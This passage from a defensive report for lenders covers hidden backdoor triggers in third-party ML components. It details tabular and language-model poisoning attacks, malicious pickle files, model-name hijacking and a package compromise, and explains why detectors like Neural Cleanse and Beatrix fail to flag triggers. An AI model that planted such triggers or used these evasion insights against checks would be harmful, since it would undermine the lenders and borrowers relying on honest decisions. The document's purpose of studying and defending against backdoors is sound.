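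In the main experiments, Tajalli and colleagues converted the altered records back to ordinary categories, and the victim then applied its own encoding. They also describe a scenario in which users adopt the new encoding, which would make the attack simpler. An encoding from another party is itself a feature component, because its code and lookup table turn "self-employed" into 0.401 before the downstream model receives the record.

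A lender would rarely have reason to reject this encoding because of its accuracy. On census data, XGBoost was 85.4% accurate with it, compared with 85.9% with one-hot encoding and 85.2% with simple integer codes. The largest drop in accuracy was on bank-marketing data, where FT-Transformer fell from 87.0% with integer codes to 82.2% with this encoding.

Tajalli and colleagues did not hide a rule in the encoding itself, so their work does not show that a tampered lookup table works as a backdoor. Recounting the categories in the underlying data would expose a tampered table entry but not poisoned training records, because their attack changes the counts only slightly.

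### Success rates on five datasets

Tajalli and colleagues tested backdoor attacks on four models (XGBoost, TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) using census income, bank marketing, forest cover, credit-card fraud and particle physics data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack success rate was above 90% in most settings. It was at least 94.9% in all the forest, card-fraud and physics results. On the two smaller datasets, census and bank marketing, it ranged from 82.6% to 99.1%, apart from one entry of 10.00%. That entry is probably a misprint for 100%, since the same model and target reached 100% at every higher poisoning rate.

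The researchers calculated the shifts for XGBoost on TabNet, without using any knowledge of the final model. The attack worked about as well as it did on the neural networks. They also uploaded poisoned datasets to Google's AutoML, a cloud service that automatically prepares data and builds a model. At a 2% poisoning rate, the trigger succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on the five datasets, and the service gave no warning. Most of the detectors they tried also missed the attack.

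These figures probably overstate the effect of the poisoning itself. Tajalli and colleagues calculated the shifts to push even a clean model towards the target class, and the main results include no clean-model baseline. Pleiter and colleagues found the same problem in their physics data, where their in-range trigger values made even a clean model predict the target class in most cases.

### Why an earlier trigger failed on census data

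Tajalli and colleagues compared their attack with the in-range trigger of Pleiter and colleagues. They added a crude alternative adapted from image research, which puts random but valid values in about 8% of the fields. On the forest, card-fraud and physics data, all three methods succeeded more than 93% of the time. The other two datasets produced very different results at a 2% poisoning rate:

| Data | Trigger | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
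|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Most common values in three fields | 15.2% | 17.5% | 2.0% | 18.6% |
| Census income | Random valid values | 86.8% | 87.8% | 53.0% | 100.0% |
| Census income | Calculated shifts | 99.6% | 93.4% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Bank marketing | Most common values in three fields | 28.8% | 78.1% | 24.2% | 99.3% |
| Bank marketing | Random valid values | 96.0% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 99.7% |
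| Bank marketing | Calculated shifts | 99.9% | 100.0% | 88.2% | 97.3% |

The two papers do not directly contradict each other, because Pleiter and colleagues did not test census or bank-marketing data, and both papers report high success on the datasets they share. *CatBack*'s three authors all worked on the earlier paper, so they are unlikely to have misapplied its method.

The number of altered records may be part of the explanation. At 2%, 520 census training records were altered, whereas 2% of Loan would be more than 11,000. But with the same number of altered records, random trigger values did far better than the most common ones, so the choice of values probably matters more. A field's most common value appears in many unaltered records, and the census data has only five numerical fields to combine, so a model may have had trouble distinguishing records with the trigger from ordinary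 ones.

Pleiter and colleagues had already found that minimum and maximum values worked at lower poisoning rates, but they chose the most common values because these attract less attention. On small datasets, a simple trigger made of common values may therefore be unreliable. The calculated shifts largely avoided this weakness.

### An insurer's mixed results

Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for the German insurer Debeka, provide a counterexample in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*. They built a neural network and a boosted-tree model, the same general type as XGBoost, on each of two public insurance datasets. Their triggers were hand-picked combinations of plausible values.

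The first dataset concerned health insurance, and the models predicted how much a customer would claim. Adding one false record to about 11,000 genuine ones halved the prediction for a customer with the same details. A few more false records lowered predictions for other people who shared a combination of attributes such as disease, city and occupation. The models' overall error did not noticeably change.

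The second dataset covered vehicle insurance fraud and had about 12,300 training records. In most cases, the researchers had to add at least 200 identical copies of a false claim before the models classed even that claim as legitimate. When they varied the copies, as an attacker might do to make them less obvious, even 1,000 added records, about 8% of the original training set, barely affected the boosted trees. One trigger, which included a make of car that appeared only three times in the training data, partly worked on the neural network, but not reliably.

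Kühlem and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The health data had fewer fields and more rare categories that strongly affected the prediction. The health models were also more complex, and a much more complex boosted-tree version of the fraud model was far easier to backdoor. The fraud models flagged 44% of legitimate claims, which may have made it harder to turn a "fraud" prediction into a "legitimate" one. A credit model that declines many good applicants to avoid defaults might resist approval triggers in the same way, but the study included no credit models.

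The attack on vehicle claims failed, but a dataset of that size can still be backdoored. The bank-marketing data in *CatBack* has only 11,162 records, and altering 1% of the training records was enough for success rates above 80% in nearly every setting. The main difference may be that Tajalli and colleagues calculated their trigger. Kühlem and colleagues ran an automated search that found no substantially better values, but it covered only variations of their three original patterns.

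Ordinary preprocessing can also remove a trigger by accident. If a pipeline deletes duplicate records, 200 identical false claims become one. If it drops rare categories, a trigger that depends on one of them disappears. An outsider who does not know the pipeline may therefore fail, while a supplier that writes the preprocessing can make sure its trigger survives.

### From poisoned data to a delivered component

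Nearly all these attacks altered a model's training records. As with the missing-value trigger of Joe and colleagues, a component supplier could normally do this only to a model it trains itself, where it can poison any share of the records. The 1% and 3% figures show that tabular models learn triggers easily, but they do not measure how hard it is to tamper with a component.

*Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who trains a model and releases it for download. Jev is a commercial model that reads text and returns a choice, a yes-or-no answer or a rating, with probabilities. The researchers planted backdoors in NanoJev, a separate open model they could train themselves.

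Their paper illustrates the threat with a hypothetical model that stops sending suspicious bank transfers for fraud review when a short nonsense word appears in the text. The attack they measured made a model send customer-support tickets to the billing team when the trigger was present. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, it succeeded 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 2% for the original model. Accuracy on ordinary inputs rose from 84% to between 90% and 94%, because the poisoned training also taught the model its tasks. Someone choosing between the models on accuracy alone would therefore have picked the backdoored one, as in the house-number test by Jia and colleagues.

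Another AI model wrote the experiment's 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples. The experiment shows that a downloaded decision model can contain a text trigger, which matters for free-text fields and transaction descriptions. It does not show how such a trigger would perform in fraud detection or lending.

Some newer tabular models can be backdoored without any change to their weights. TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL base each prediction on a table of labelled examples supplied with the new record. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) altered 10 of 2,000 examples and achieved attack success rates of 96% to 100%. They used network-intrusion data and a trigger far outside the normal range, so a basic range check would have found the trigger. When the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled records to include, filling up to 20% of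 the table with borderline cases did not systematically reduce accuracy. If a supplier provides the example records with such a model, the lender has to vet those records as part of the component.

### Which fields an applicant can change

None of the five *CatBack* datasets records loan approvals. Of the studies in this section, only those by Xie and colleagues and Pleiter and colleagues used loan data. Both teams could set the trigger fields to any value, which a real applicant cannot do.

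Verification rules out many triggers that work in an experiment. Kühlem and colleagues note that giving a false age on a health-insurance application can invalidate the contract. A lender may likewise check stated income against a payslip or bank transactions, and verify identity and address. The census data in *CatBack* includes race and family relationship, and a trigger that required changing those answers would be of little use to a real person.

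An applicant can still choose the loan amount and term, leave optional fields blank, and often write free text. There is little evidence on triggers limited to these choices. Pleiter and colleagues showed that even an unimportant field can carry a trigger, but they used out-of-range values that a form should reject. Their in-range trigger used the three most important fields, which a lender is more likely to verify. An employee or broker who can edit an application after verification does not face these limits.

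## Checking a component's origin, code and files

Before a component processes any application, a lender can check who made it, what it contains and whether its files match the ones the supplier released. These checks are much better at finding ordinary malicious software than at finding a hidden trigger.

Malicious software runs when someone loads or installs the component. It typically steals passwords or gives an outsider control of the machine, and it leaves evidence such as a connection to an unknown address. A learned backdoor does nothing to the computer, and because it is in the weights, there is no separate code to find. A reviewer can read a rule hidden in preprocessing code, but the rule contains nothing that a malware scanner would flag.

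### Listing every outside part

For the $12,000 loan application in the first section, an inventory would include the payslip reader, the transaction encoder, the code and tables that prepare the typed fields, and any score the lender buys. It should also cover the parts inside a vendor's product, which the lender usually has to ask the vendor about. For each part, the lender records the supplier, exact version, training data, base model, and how it receives updates.

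A bill of materials is a standard, machine-readable version of such a list. SPDX and CycloneDX are common formats. According to TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, the AI profile in SPDX 3.0 covers a model's name, version, authors, datasets, origin and software dependencies. TrendAI, which sells security software, also warns that a bill of materials is poorly suited to detecting backdoors. The list can be complete and accurate even if a listed model has a trigger.

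The base model is easy to overlook. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. One of them, a text classifier, had 24 fine-tuned descendants, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. The researchers also found 3,757 of the flagged models in the code of 5,040 public software projects, although the most referenced one was a test model that developers mostly use in automated software checks.

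The inventory is most useful when someone discovers a problem in a published model or package, because the lender can quickly tell whether it is affected. A listed part is not necessarily safe, and a vendor may leave parts out.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. A digital signature links hashes to the identity of whoever signed them. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a free tool that signs models of any format or size.

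The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes a procedure for detecting changed files. The supplier computes a hash for each file, lists the hashes in a document called a manifest, and signs the manifest. The lender verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes from the files on its own disk, and compares them with the manifest. If everything matches, nobody has changed the files since the supplier signed them. The lender should run these checks immediately after downloading the component and ideally again just before loading it.

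The manifest has to cover everything the component uses. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that a supplier who signs only the weights leaves the templates and configuration files around them unprotected. A feature component's preprocessing code and lookup tables also need protection.

A valid signature shows that the file is the one the supplier released, but it doesn't show that the supplier is honest. Snoogle, the dishonest supplier in the first section, could validly sign its backdoored loan classifier. An insider could also alter the model between training and signing, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible.

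Signatures also help only if someone checks them. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing the check on download is still manual. Nguyen and colleagues looked for common patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found no sign that developers verified where a model came from. They examined only the code connected to the model's name, so they could have missed checks elsewhere in a company's systems.

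### File formats that can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file executes instructions that can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the lender's machine. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found pickle files in about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Lenders are likely to encounter the format because scikit-learn, a popular library for tabular models, saves its models with pickle or a related format called joblib.

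The safetensors format stores only weights, so a file in this format contains no code to run. The simplest policy is to refuse pickle files and ask the supplier for safetensors. The machine-learning library PyTorch has a restricted loader that permits only approved functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 sampled repositories offering only pickle files contained a model this loader would reject. Some libraries switch off the restriction to make such models work, so a lender should check the setting. The lender should also leave off the "trust_remote_code" option in Hugging Face's software, which lets a model's repository run its own code during loading. Nguyen and colleagues found developers using this option with flagged models.

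If a supplier cannot provide a safer format, a scanner offers some protection. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) compared their own tool, ModelShield, with four scanners that examine a file without running it. ModelShield runs the model and records its calls to the operating system.

| Tool | Found, of 84 malicious test files | False alarms, of 252 harmless files | Found, of 41 malicious models on Hugging Face |
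|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the last column is guaranteed, because the 41 models are the ones it detected. Many of the files it missed in the first column ran but did something harmless, such as printing a message. The other scanners raised many false alarms. In a sample of 10,000 models, they flagged 565 between them, of which only eight turned out to be malicious. A lender therefore needs someone who can investigate warnings, and cannot assume that an unflagged file is safe.

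The 41 models were among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, or about one in 2,600. Ali and Case classed two as real-world malware. One gave an outsider remote control of any machine that loaded it, and 108 people or systems downloaded it in the three days before detection. A basic check of its files would have raised suspicion, because the model should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights but came with a 10-kilobyte file. By 19 August, further scanning had found another 105 malicious models. SC Media reported that in an earlier case, discovered by ReversingLabs, at least two malicious models got past Hugging Face's own scanner.

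TensorFlow's SavedModel format needs care, as pickle does. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* advises treating SavedModel files as packaged code, because they contain the model's computations as well as its weights. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) reports that scanners on public model sites missed some malicious uses of legitimate TensorFlow functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks through SavedModel, so pickle is the more urgent concern.

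A safe format prevents the file from running malicious code on the lender's computers, but the weights in it can still contain a backdoor. Running the model under observation is unlikely to reveal it. Ali and Case acknowledge that malicious code triggered by a particular input may stay inactive during their test. A learned backdoor would make no unusual request to the operating system even if its trigger were present.

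### Reading the code and the model graph

The next check is to look through the preprocessing code and the model graph for the signs described earlier, such as constants nobody can explain or a branch that bypasses the main layers. The reviewer should read the exact files the lender will install, because the supplier's public source code may be different.

A coverage tool, which records the lines of code that run, can help narrow the review. If the lender runs a year of past applications through the component, the tool will show which rules none of them activated. Most of these rules will handle legitimate rare cases, but the reviewer can ask the supplier about them. The reviewer should also ask about rows of a lookup table that no application has used.

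A careful review can confirm that every rule in the readable code has a business explanation and that the graph contains no unexplained path, but it cannot show what behavior the learned weights encode.

### Rebuilding from source

Reviewing source code is useful only if the delivered component was built from it. The lender can test this by building the component from that source and comparing the hash of the result with the hash of the delivered file. This often works for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that over 96% of packages in the Debian operating system produced identical files when rebuilt in continuous tests. The method should also work well for preprocessing code.

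Models are harder to rebuild. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories of quantized language models, whose publishers had rounded the weights to fewer bits so the models would run on smaller computers. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the rounding and verify the result. In a trial on four of them, the researchers could not reproduce any file in the most common compressed format from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly. A lender whose document reader uses such a model can ask the supplier for these settings.

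An exact match proves only that the file came from the stated inputs. If the original weights contain a backdoor, the rebuilt file will contain it too. Repeating the training is more thorough, but the supplier may have tampered with the random numbers used in it, as in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues. A lender that reused the supplier's random numbers could reproduce the backdoored model and get a matching hash. If the lender generated its own numbers, it would avoid this kind of tampering, but its model would not match the supplier's file, so it could only compare how the two models behave.

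Many commercial suppliers will not release their training data or source code. A signed build record is a weaker alternative to releasing them. SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, provides for records of the source repository and build environment, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). The lender then has a specific account of how the supplier built the component, but cannot repeat the build.

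### Fixing the version

Once a component has passed these checks, the lender should store its own copy and load only that copy. Downloading the component again by name is risky because someone else can take over the name. For example, when a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old name. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, took over abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed, and uploaded its own models under the old titles. When the group deployed these models through the two services, it gained access to the machines running them.

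Thousands of open-source projects also referred to models under names that anyone could register. In some cases, the publisher had moved the model to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face then redirected downloads to the new account, so they kept working and users had no warning that the old name was available. Unit 42's work was a demonstration, not a criminal attack. Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared.

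Criminals compromised LiteLLM, a widely used Python package for connecting software to language models. They published two malicious releases on 24 March 2026, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Datadog traces the attack to the compromise five days earlier of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their build process. The attack on Trivy exposed an access token, according to the official advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduced. Two malicious versions of another package, Telnyx, appeared three days after the LiteLLM releases.

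Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that one of the LiteLLM releases had credential-stealing code in a file that Python runs automatically, so installing the package was enough to activate it. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, citing the security company Snyk, says that the releases were available for about three hours and that users normally download the package about 3.4 million times a day. The Next Web (2026) puts the number of credentials potentially exposed at 500,000. A lender that had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version would not have installed either release, but a lender that always installed the latest version could have received a malicious one without anyone deciding to install it. The attack is also a reason to include security scanners and build tools in the inventory.

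Pinning the component to one version keeps any faults it already has, including a backdoor, and delays security fixes. The lender will have to update eventually, and should then repeat all the checks. The reviewer can concentrate on the lines of code that changed, but retraining can change all the weights, so the new version also needs a full set of behavioural tests.

### Whether it has happened to a lender

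The criminal attacks described here used code that ran during installation or loading. Such attacks could affect a lender as easily as any other company, but neither these attacks nor the poisoning cases in NIST's taxonomy include a confirmed trigger in a lender's decision system. The risk of hidden triggers in credit decisions is therefore inferred from experiments, and these incidents can't be used to estimate how often such triggers occur.

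A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried this kind of attack. If a borrower with a triggered approval defaults, the loan looks much like any other bad loan. TrendAI notes that many organisations test models only for their intended use, which would leave a trigger undiscovered. A lender that found one might also prefer not to publicise it.

### When the vendor offers only an interface

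A small lender may send applications to a vendor's online service and receive only features or a score. The lender then has no files to hash or code to read, and may have no control over updates.

The closest substitute is a set of signed claims from the vendor. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes claims about the identity of a model file, the process and inputs that produced it, and its properties, such as a test result. A lender can ask for all three, along with a bill of materials, each time the vendor releases a new version. These give the lender a record to rely on if a claim proves false, though the contract determines what it can then demand. The lender still cannot confirm that the model behind the interface is the one described in the claims.

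A vendor can truthfully say that its scans found no malware in a model with a learned backdoor. So the lender should ask separately about "supply chain model poisoning", the term in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, and how the vendor tested for it.

The lender can also ask the vendor to include a version number with every response and store that number with the application. To check that the vendor reports changes, the lender can regularly resubmit a fixed set of invented applications and compare the results. If the features or scores change but the version number does not, the vendor should explain why. Identical results are less informative, because an update could add a trigger without affecting any of the test applications.

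If the vendor will not show its files to customers, it may still let an independent specialist examine them under a confidentiality agreement. Small lenders that use the same service could share the cost.

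## Testing a component for hidden triggers

A lender that has checked the files and read the code still does not know what the learned weights do. To find out, it has to run the component on test applications or analyse the weights. A *black-box test* uses only inputs and outputs, so it also works on a vendor's online service. A *white-box test* also uses the code, architecture and weights. Most published tests come from research on images, and several work much less well on tabular data.

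### Why ordinary validation misses a trigger

Lenders normally validate a component by scoring a sample of past applications and comparing the results with what happened to the loans. If a fraction $p$ of applications contain the trigger, a random sample of $n$ applications includes at least one of them with probability

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one application in a million contains the trigger, 100,000 random tests have a 9.5% chance of including one. A 95% chance requires about 3 million tests. Even then, the lender would see one surprising approval among 3 million results, and it would look like an ordinary error. Past applications may not contain the trigger at all, because nobody had a reason to use it before the component went into service. In that case, testing the component on past applications would not reveal the trigger, however large the sample.

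A systematic search does better against a simple trigger. Suppose a form has 60 fields with 100 possible values each, and the tester starts from one declined application. Changing one field at a time takes 6,000 tests. Changing every pair of fields takes about 18 million, or five hours at 1,000 tests a second. Covering every combination of three fields takes

$$\binom{60}{3} \times 100^3 = 34{,}220 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 34 \text{ billion}$$

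tests, which would last about 13 months at the same speed.

The tester can shorten the search by focusing on fields that an applicant can change without anyone checking, such as the loan amount, the term and the optional questions. With eight such fields, the three-field search needs 56 million tests and takes about 16 hours. It would miss a trigger that uses four fields, or one meant for an employee who can edit verified data. It is also impractical for a payslip image or a year of transactions, which can vary in too many ways to list.

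### Comparison with a reference component

A search like this will change many decisions, mostly for good reasons. A *reference component*, which is an independently obtained module for the same job, helps the tester pick out the changes that need explaining. The comparison has four steps:

1. Run the same test applications through both components.
2. Fit a downstream model to each one. The raw outputs of two encoders are not comparable, because the third number from one may have nothing to do with the third number from the other.
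3. List the applications whose two scores differ most.
4. Restore the changed fields one at a time to find out which of them caused the difference.

A higher income should improve the result with both components. If a particular loan amount greatly improves the result with only one of them, the supplier should explain why. Components without triggers also give different results for some applicants, so a large difference that always follows the same change is better evidence of a trigger than the number of differences.

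Comparing components from two suppliers requires access only to their interfaces, but it cannot reveal a trigger that is absent from the test applications. It can also fail if both suppliers built on the same public model, since a backdoor in that model could be in both components.

When the supplier adapted a published model, a lender that has the weights can make a more direct comparison by downloading the original and examining how the weights differ. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes this as significantly easier than examining a model trained from scratch. It is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on hidden triggers run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency.

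If no reference component exists, the lender may be able to make a substitute through distillation, training several "student" models to imitate the component. Reese and colleagues report that a statistical test on the weights could detect differences between a backdoored model and its students. They count this among the most successful methods when the tester has little data.

### Reconstructing the trigger

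Neural Cleanse, a method published in 2019, looks for triggers by searching, for each possible outcome, for the smallest change that makes the model give that outcome for many different inputs. An outcome that needs a much smaller change than the others is suspicious, because a backdoor allows a small change to produce it. The search calculates how the output responds to slight changes in each input value, so the tester needs the model's weights and some ordinary inputs, but not the training data.

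To decide what counts as "much smaller", the method compares each size with the median. If $L_i$ is the size of the change for outcome $i$, the anomaly index is

$$A_i = \frac{|L_i - \text{median}(L)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. An index above 2 raises the alarm. Suppose a model has seven outcomes, and the changes have sizes 38, 39, 40, 40, 41, 42 and 5. The median is 40 and the MAD is 1, so the last outcome has an index of 35/1.4826, or about 24.

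This calculation breaks down when there are only two outcomes, such as approve and decline. If the two sizes are $a$ and $b$, the median is halfway between them. Both are then at a distance of $|a-b|/2$ from it, so the MAD is also $|a-b|/2$, and

$$A = \frac{|a-b|/2}{1.4826 \times |a-b|/2} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67.$$

With only two outcomes, the index is 0.67 whether approval needs a tiny change or an enormous one, so it can never reach 2. There is no group of normal values to compare the suspicious one with.

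Tajalli and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse against their CatBack attack on three neural networks and five datasets, and the index stayed below 2 in every test. They count this as a complete failure of the detector. But four of the datasets have only two outcomes, and 11 of the 12 scores for backdoored models on them were between 0.66 and 0.68, as the formula predicts. The formula does not explain the other score, 0.37. The clean models scored almost the same. These results would have been much the same for any attack, so they are little help in judging how well CatBack hides.

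The method failed even on the forest-cover data, which was a fair test because it has seven outcomes. The highest score for a backdoored model was 1.52, while a clean model scored 1.91.

A lender can avoid the two-outcome problem by comparing how large a change is needed for approval with how large a change several clean components for the same job need. Pleiter and colleagues also point to a later algorithm by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis for two-outcome models, though they did not test it.

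Triggers are also hard to find in tabular data because a small change to one important field can legitimately reverse a decision. Pleiter and colleagues tried every value of each field, including some slightly outside the normal range, and compared a clean model with backdoored ones. On the forest data, high values of the field "elevation" pushed even the clean model towards a single class. These false signals made the real trigger in that field hard to distinguish, but they disappeared when the trigger was in "slope", a less important field. Running the search a second time with the most important fields held fixed may therefore help. When the trigger used two fields, changing only one of them did not fully activate it, and the search was more likely to pick an important field that was not part of the trigger.

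An encoder produces no outcomes for a test to work backwards from. DECREE, a 2023 method for encoders, instead relies on a backdoored encoder giving very different inputs nearly the same embedding once they contain the trigger. It searches for a change to the inputs that has this effect, then measures how small the change is. The lender can therefore test the encoder before building a downstream model. However, *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that DECREE needs some of the encoder's training data. A lender could substitute its own loan applications, but DECREE was designed for image encoders, and the studies of tabular backdoors did not try it.

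### Analysing the model's internal values

When a neural network processes a record, each neuron produces a number called an activation. Poisoned training records can produce an unusual pattern of activations, even if every value in the record looks normal. Spectral Signatures looks for this pattern as follows:

1. Run every training record through the model and save the activations from one of the last layers. Pleiter and colleagues saved 64 numbers per record.
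2. Find the direction in which these sets of numbers vary most.
3. Score each record by how closely its activations line up with that direction.
4. Plot the scores for each outcome. A separate group of records with unusual scores may be the poisoned ones.

In trials by Pleiter and colleagues, this method separated poisoned from clean records in most of the attacks, and they judged it the best of the three defences they tried. The main exception was the physics data, where the in-range trigger affected clean and backdoored models alike. The method also mostly failed once they adapted the trigger to it. On the forest data, the poisoned records were still visible after that change, but an unpoisoned class showed a similar pattern, so a defender could easily have flagged the wrong records.

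Tajalli and colleagues gave the detector the poisoning rate, which a real defender would not know. It removed one and a half times as many records as the attack had altered, yet it failed in more than 75% of cases. The scores for the attacker's chosen outcome usually looked like those for the other outcomes, so the detector also discarded many clean records, and the model became less accurate. The detector did best on the bank-marketing data, the smallest of the five datasets.

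The bigger obstacle for a lender is that Spectral Signatures needs the poisoned training data as well as the weights, and lenders rarely have that data. A dishonest supplier could also hand over a clean version of the data.

Two general-purpose outlier detectors can be run on the data without access to the model. Isolation Forest flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and DBSCAN flags records that lie outside dense groups. On the census data, Isolation Forest flagged 520 records, none of them among the 520 that CatBack had altered. DBSCAN flagged 94 of the altered records, but also 14,204 of the 25,528 clean ones. A random selection of the same size would have included about 285 altered records. Both tools can still catch cruder triggers, such as values far outside the normal range.

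Beatrix analyzes how activations vary together. It estimates the usual relationships from clean records, measures how far other records depart from them, and turns the result into a score. It raises an alarm only when the logarithm of the score exceeds 2. In the CatBack trials, the highest logarithm was 0.11 and most were −0.39.

Tajalli and colleagues conclude that CatBack evades Beatrix, but 11 of Beatrix's 12 results on two-outcome data were exactly −0.39. This is the logarithm of 0.67, the value that Neural Cleanse always produces with two outcomes. Beatrix also uses the median and the MAD, so it probably has the same limitation. If it does, only the results on the forest data are evidence that CatBack evades it. Before buying a detector for approve-or-decline decisions, a lender should ask the vendor to show that the detector can raise an alarm when there are only two outcomes.

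### Screening applications as they arrive

A lender can examine each application before acting on the result, instead of judging the component itself. BackdoorIDS, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, checks individual inputs to image encoders. It needs no training data or clean examples and doesn't use the encoder's weights, but it has to submit altered versions of each image and obtain the resulting embeddings.

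BackdoorIDS divides an image into 256 patches and masks them one at a time in random order, recording the image's embedding at each step until three-quarters of the patches are masked. The embedding of an ordinary image changes gradually. If the image contains a trigger, the embedding hardly changes at first, because the trigger determines almost all of it, and then changes abruptly when the masking disables the trigger. BackdoorIDS groups the embeddings using DBSCAN, with a distance limit based on how close together the first five are, and flags the image if they form more than one group.

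Huang and colleagues tested the method on five combinations of attack and encoder. It caught between 82.75% and 97.00% of triggered images, more than either of two earlier methods in every test. But it also flagged between 17.38% and 28.38% of clean images. At 17.38%, a lender with 10,000 ordinary applications a month would send about 1,700 of them to manual review.

If the system refuses every flagged image, the attack success rate falls from 83–100% to 3–8%. Accuracy on ordinary images also falls, for instance from 79.1% to 65.7% on house numbers, because each false alarm counts as an error. Huang and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for the added security. A lender might not, because each false alarm would mean delaying or refusing an honest applicant. Huang and colleagues also report that other settings bring false alarms close to zero while still catching more triggers than the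 earlier methods.

The closest use in lending would be a document reader for payslips. Photographs of payslips are often heavily compressed, which could be a problem because BackdoorIDS stopped working with one of the larger encoders when JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100. It also needs about 190 embeddings per image, which could be expensive if a vendor charges per request.

The same idea might work on transaction histories if the lender masked one transaction at a time, but Huang and colleagues tested only images. It looks less promising for a form with 20 fields, because blanking out the income on an honest application could cause just as sharp a jump.

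### Pruning and fine-tuning

Fine-Pruning tries to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. The lender runs clean records through the network and deletes the neurons that respond least to them, because these may be the ones that respond to the trigger. The lender then fine-tunes what is left. The method needs the network's weights and a set of clean records, which can be the lender's own.

Pleiter and colleagues tested pruning followed by fine-tuning on an FT-Transformer model trained on the forest data. Pruning reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.7%, but it also reduced accuracy from 95.4% to 70.2%. Fine-tuning on 20,000 clean records then raised accuracy to 92.1% and the attack success rate to 4.2%.

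The researchers had to delete about half the neurons in the layers they pruned, and accuracy began to fall before the backdoor weakened. They knew when to stop because they had the trigger and could measure how often it worked. A lender does not have the trigger, so it could stop too early or damage the component for no benefit.

Tajalli and colleagues pruned up to 90% of the neurons and then fine-tuned. Their results ranged from near-complete removal to almost no effect:

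| Data | Attack success after pruning, FT-Transformer | Attack success after pruning, SAINT |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-card fraud | 0.15% | 91.49% |
| Bank marketing | 23.29% | 99.96% |
| Census income | 25.43% | 84.34% |
| Particle physics | 63.99% | 77.67% |
| Forest cover | 98.74% | 65.50% |

Before pruning, all these rates were above 93%. Pleiter and colleagues had largely repaired FT-Transformer on the forest data, but this time the attack still succeeded 98.74% of the time after pruning, and accuracy fell to 79.3%. The earlier trigger changed one field, whereas CatBack can change all of them, which may explain the difference. Tajalli and colleagues suggest that harder tasks involve more of the network's neurons, so pruning is less likely to remove only the backdoor.

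Pruning could help when a lender already distrusts a component but cannot replace it. It works poorly as a test, because a pruned component that performs well may still contain the backdoor.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, tested detectors on a larger scale. In each round, the organisers trained a set of clean and backdoored models, released some labelled examples, and kept the rest hidden. Competing teams submitted detectors to identify which hidden models were backdoored. The main measure was AUC, which here measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models as more suspicious than clean ones, with 0.5 being the score expected from guessing.

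The teams settled on two approaches, trigger reconstruction and weight analysis. Weight analysis examines the suspect model without running it. It summarises the model's weights with statistics such as their average and spread, and uses a classifier trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored.

Reese and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Models under test | AUC, weight analysis | AUC, trigger reconstruction |
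|---|---|---|
| PDF malware detectors | 0.99 | Not reported |
| Android malware detectors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Object detectors for images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Large language models | Not reported | 1.00 |

The PDF malware detectors are the most similar to a credit model. Each was a small network that classified a document as safe or malicious from 135 numbers, such as its page count. The 0.99 result is encouraging for lenders that use small networks on tabular data. The network-traffic classifiers were larger image-type networks, and neither approach did well on them.

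Weight analysis generally became less effective as models grew. Reese and colleagues explain that a large network doing a simple task has spare capacity where a backdoor can be hidden. A large transaction encoder feeding a yes-or-no decision may have such spare capacity.

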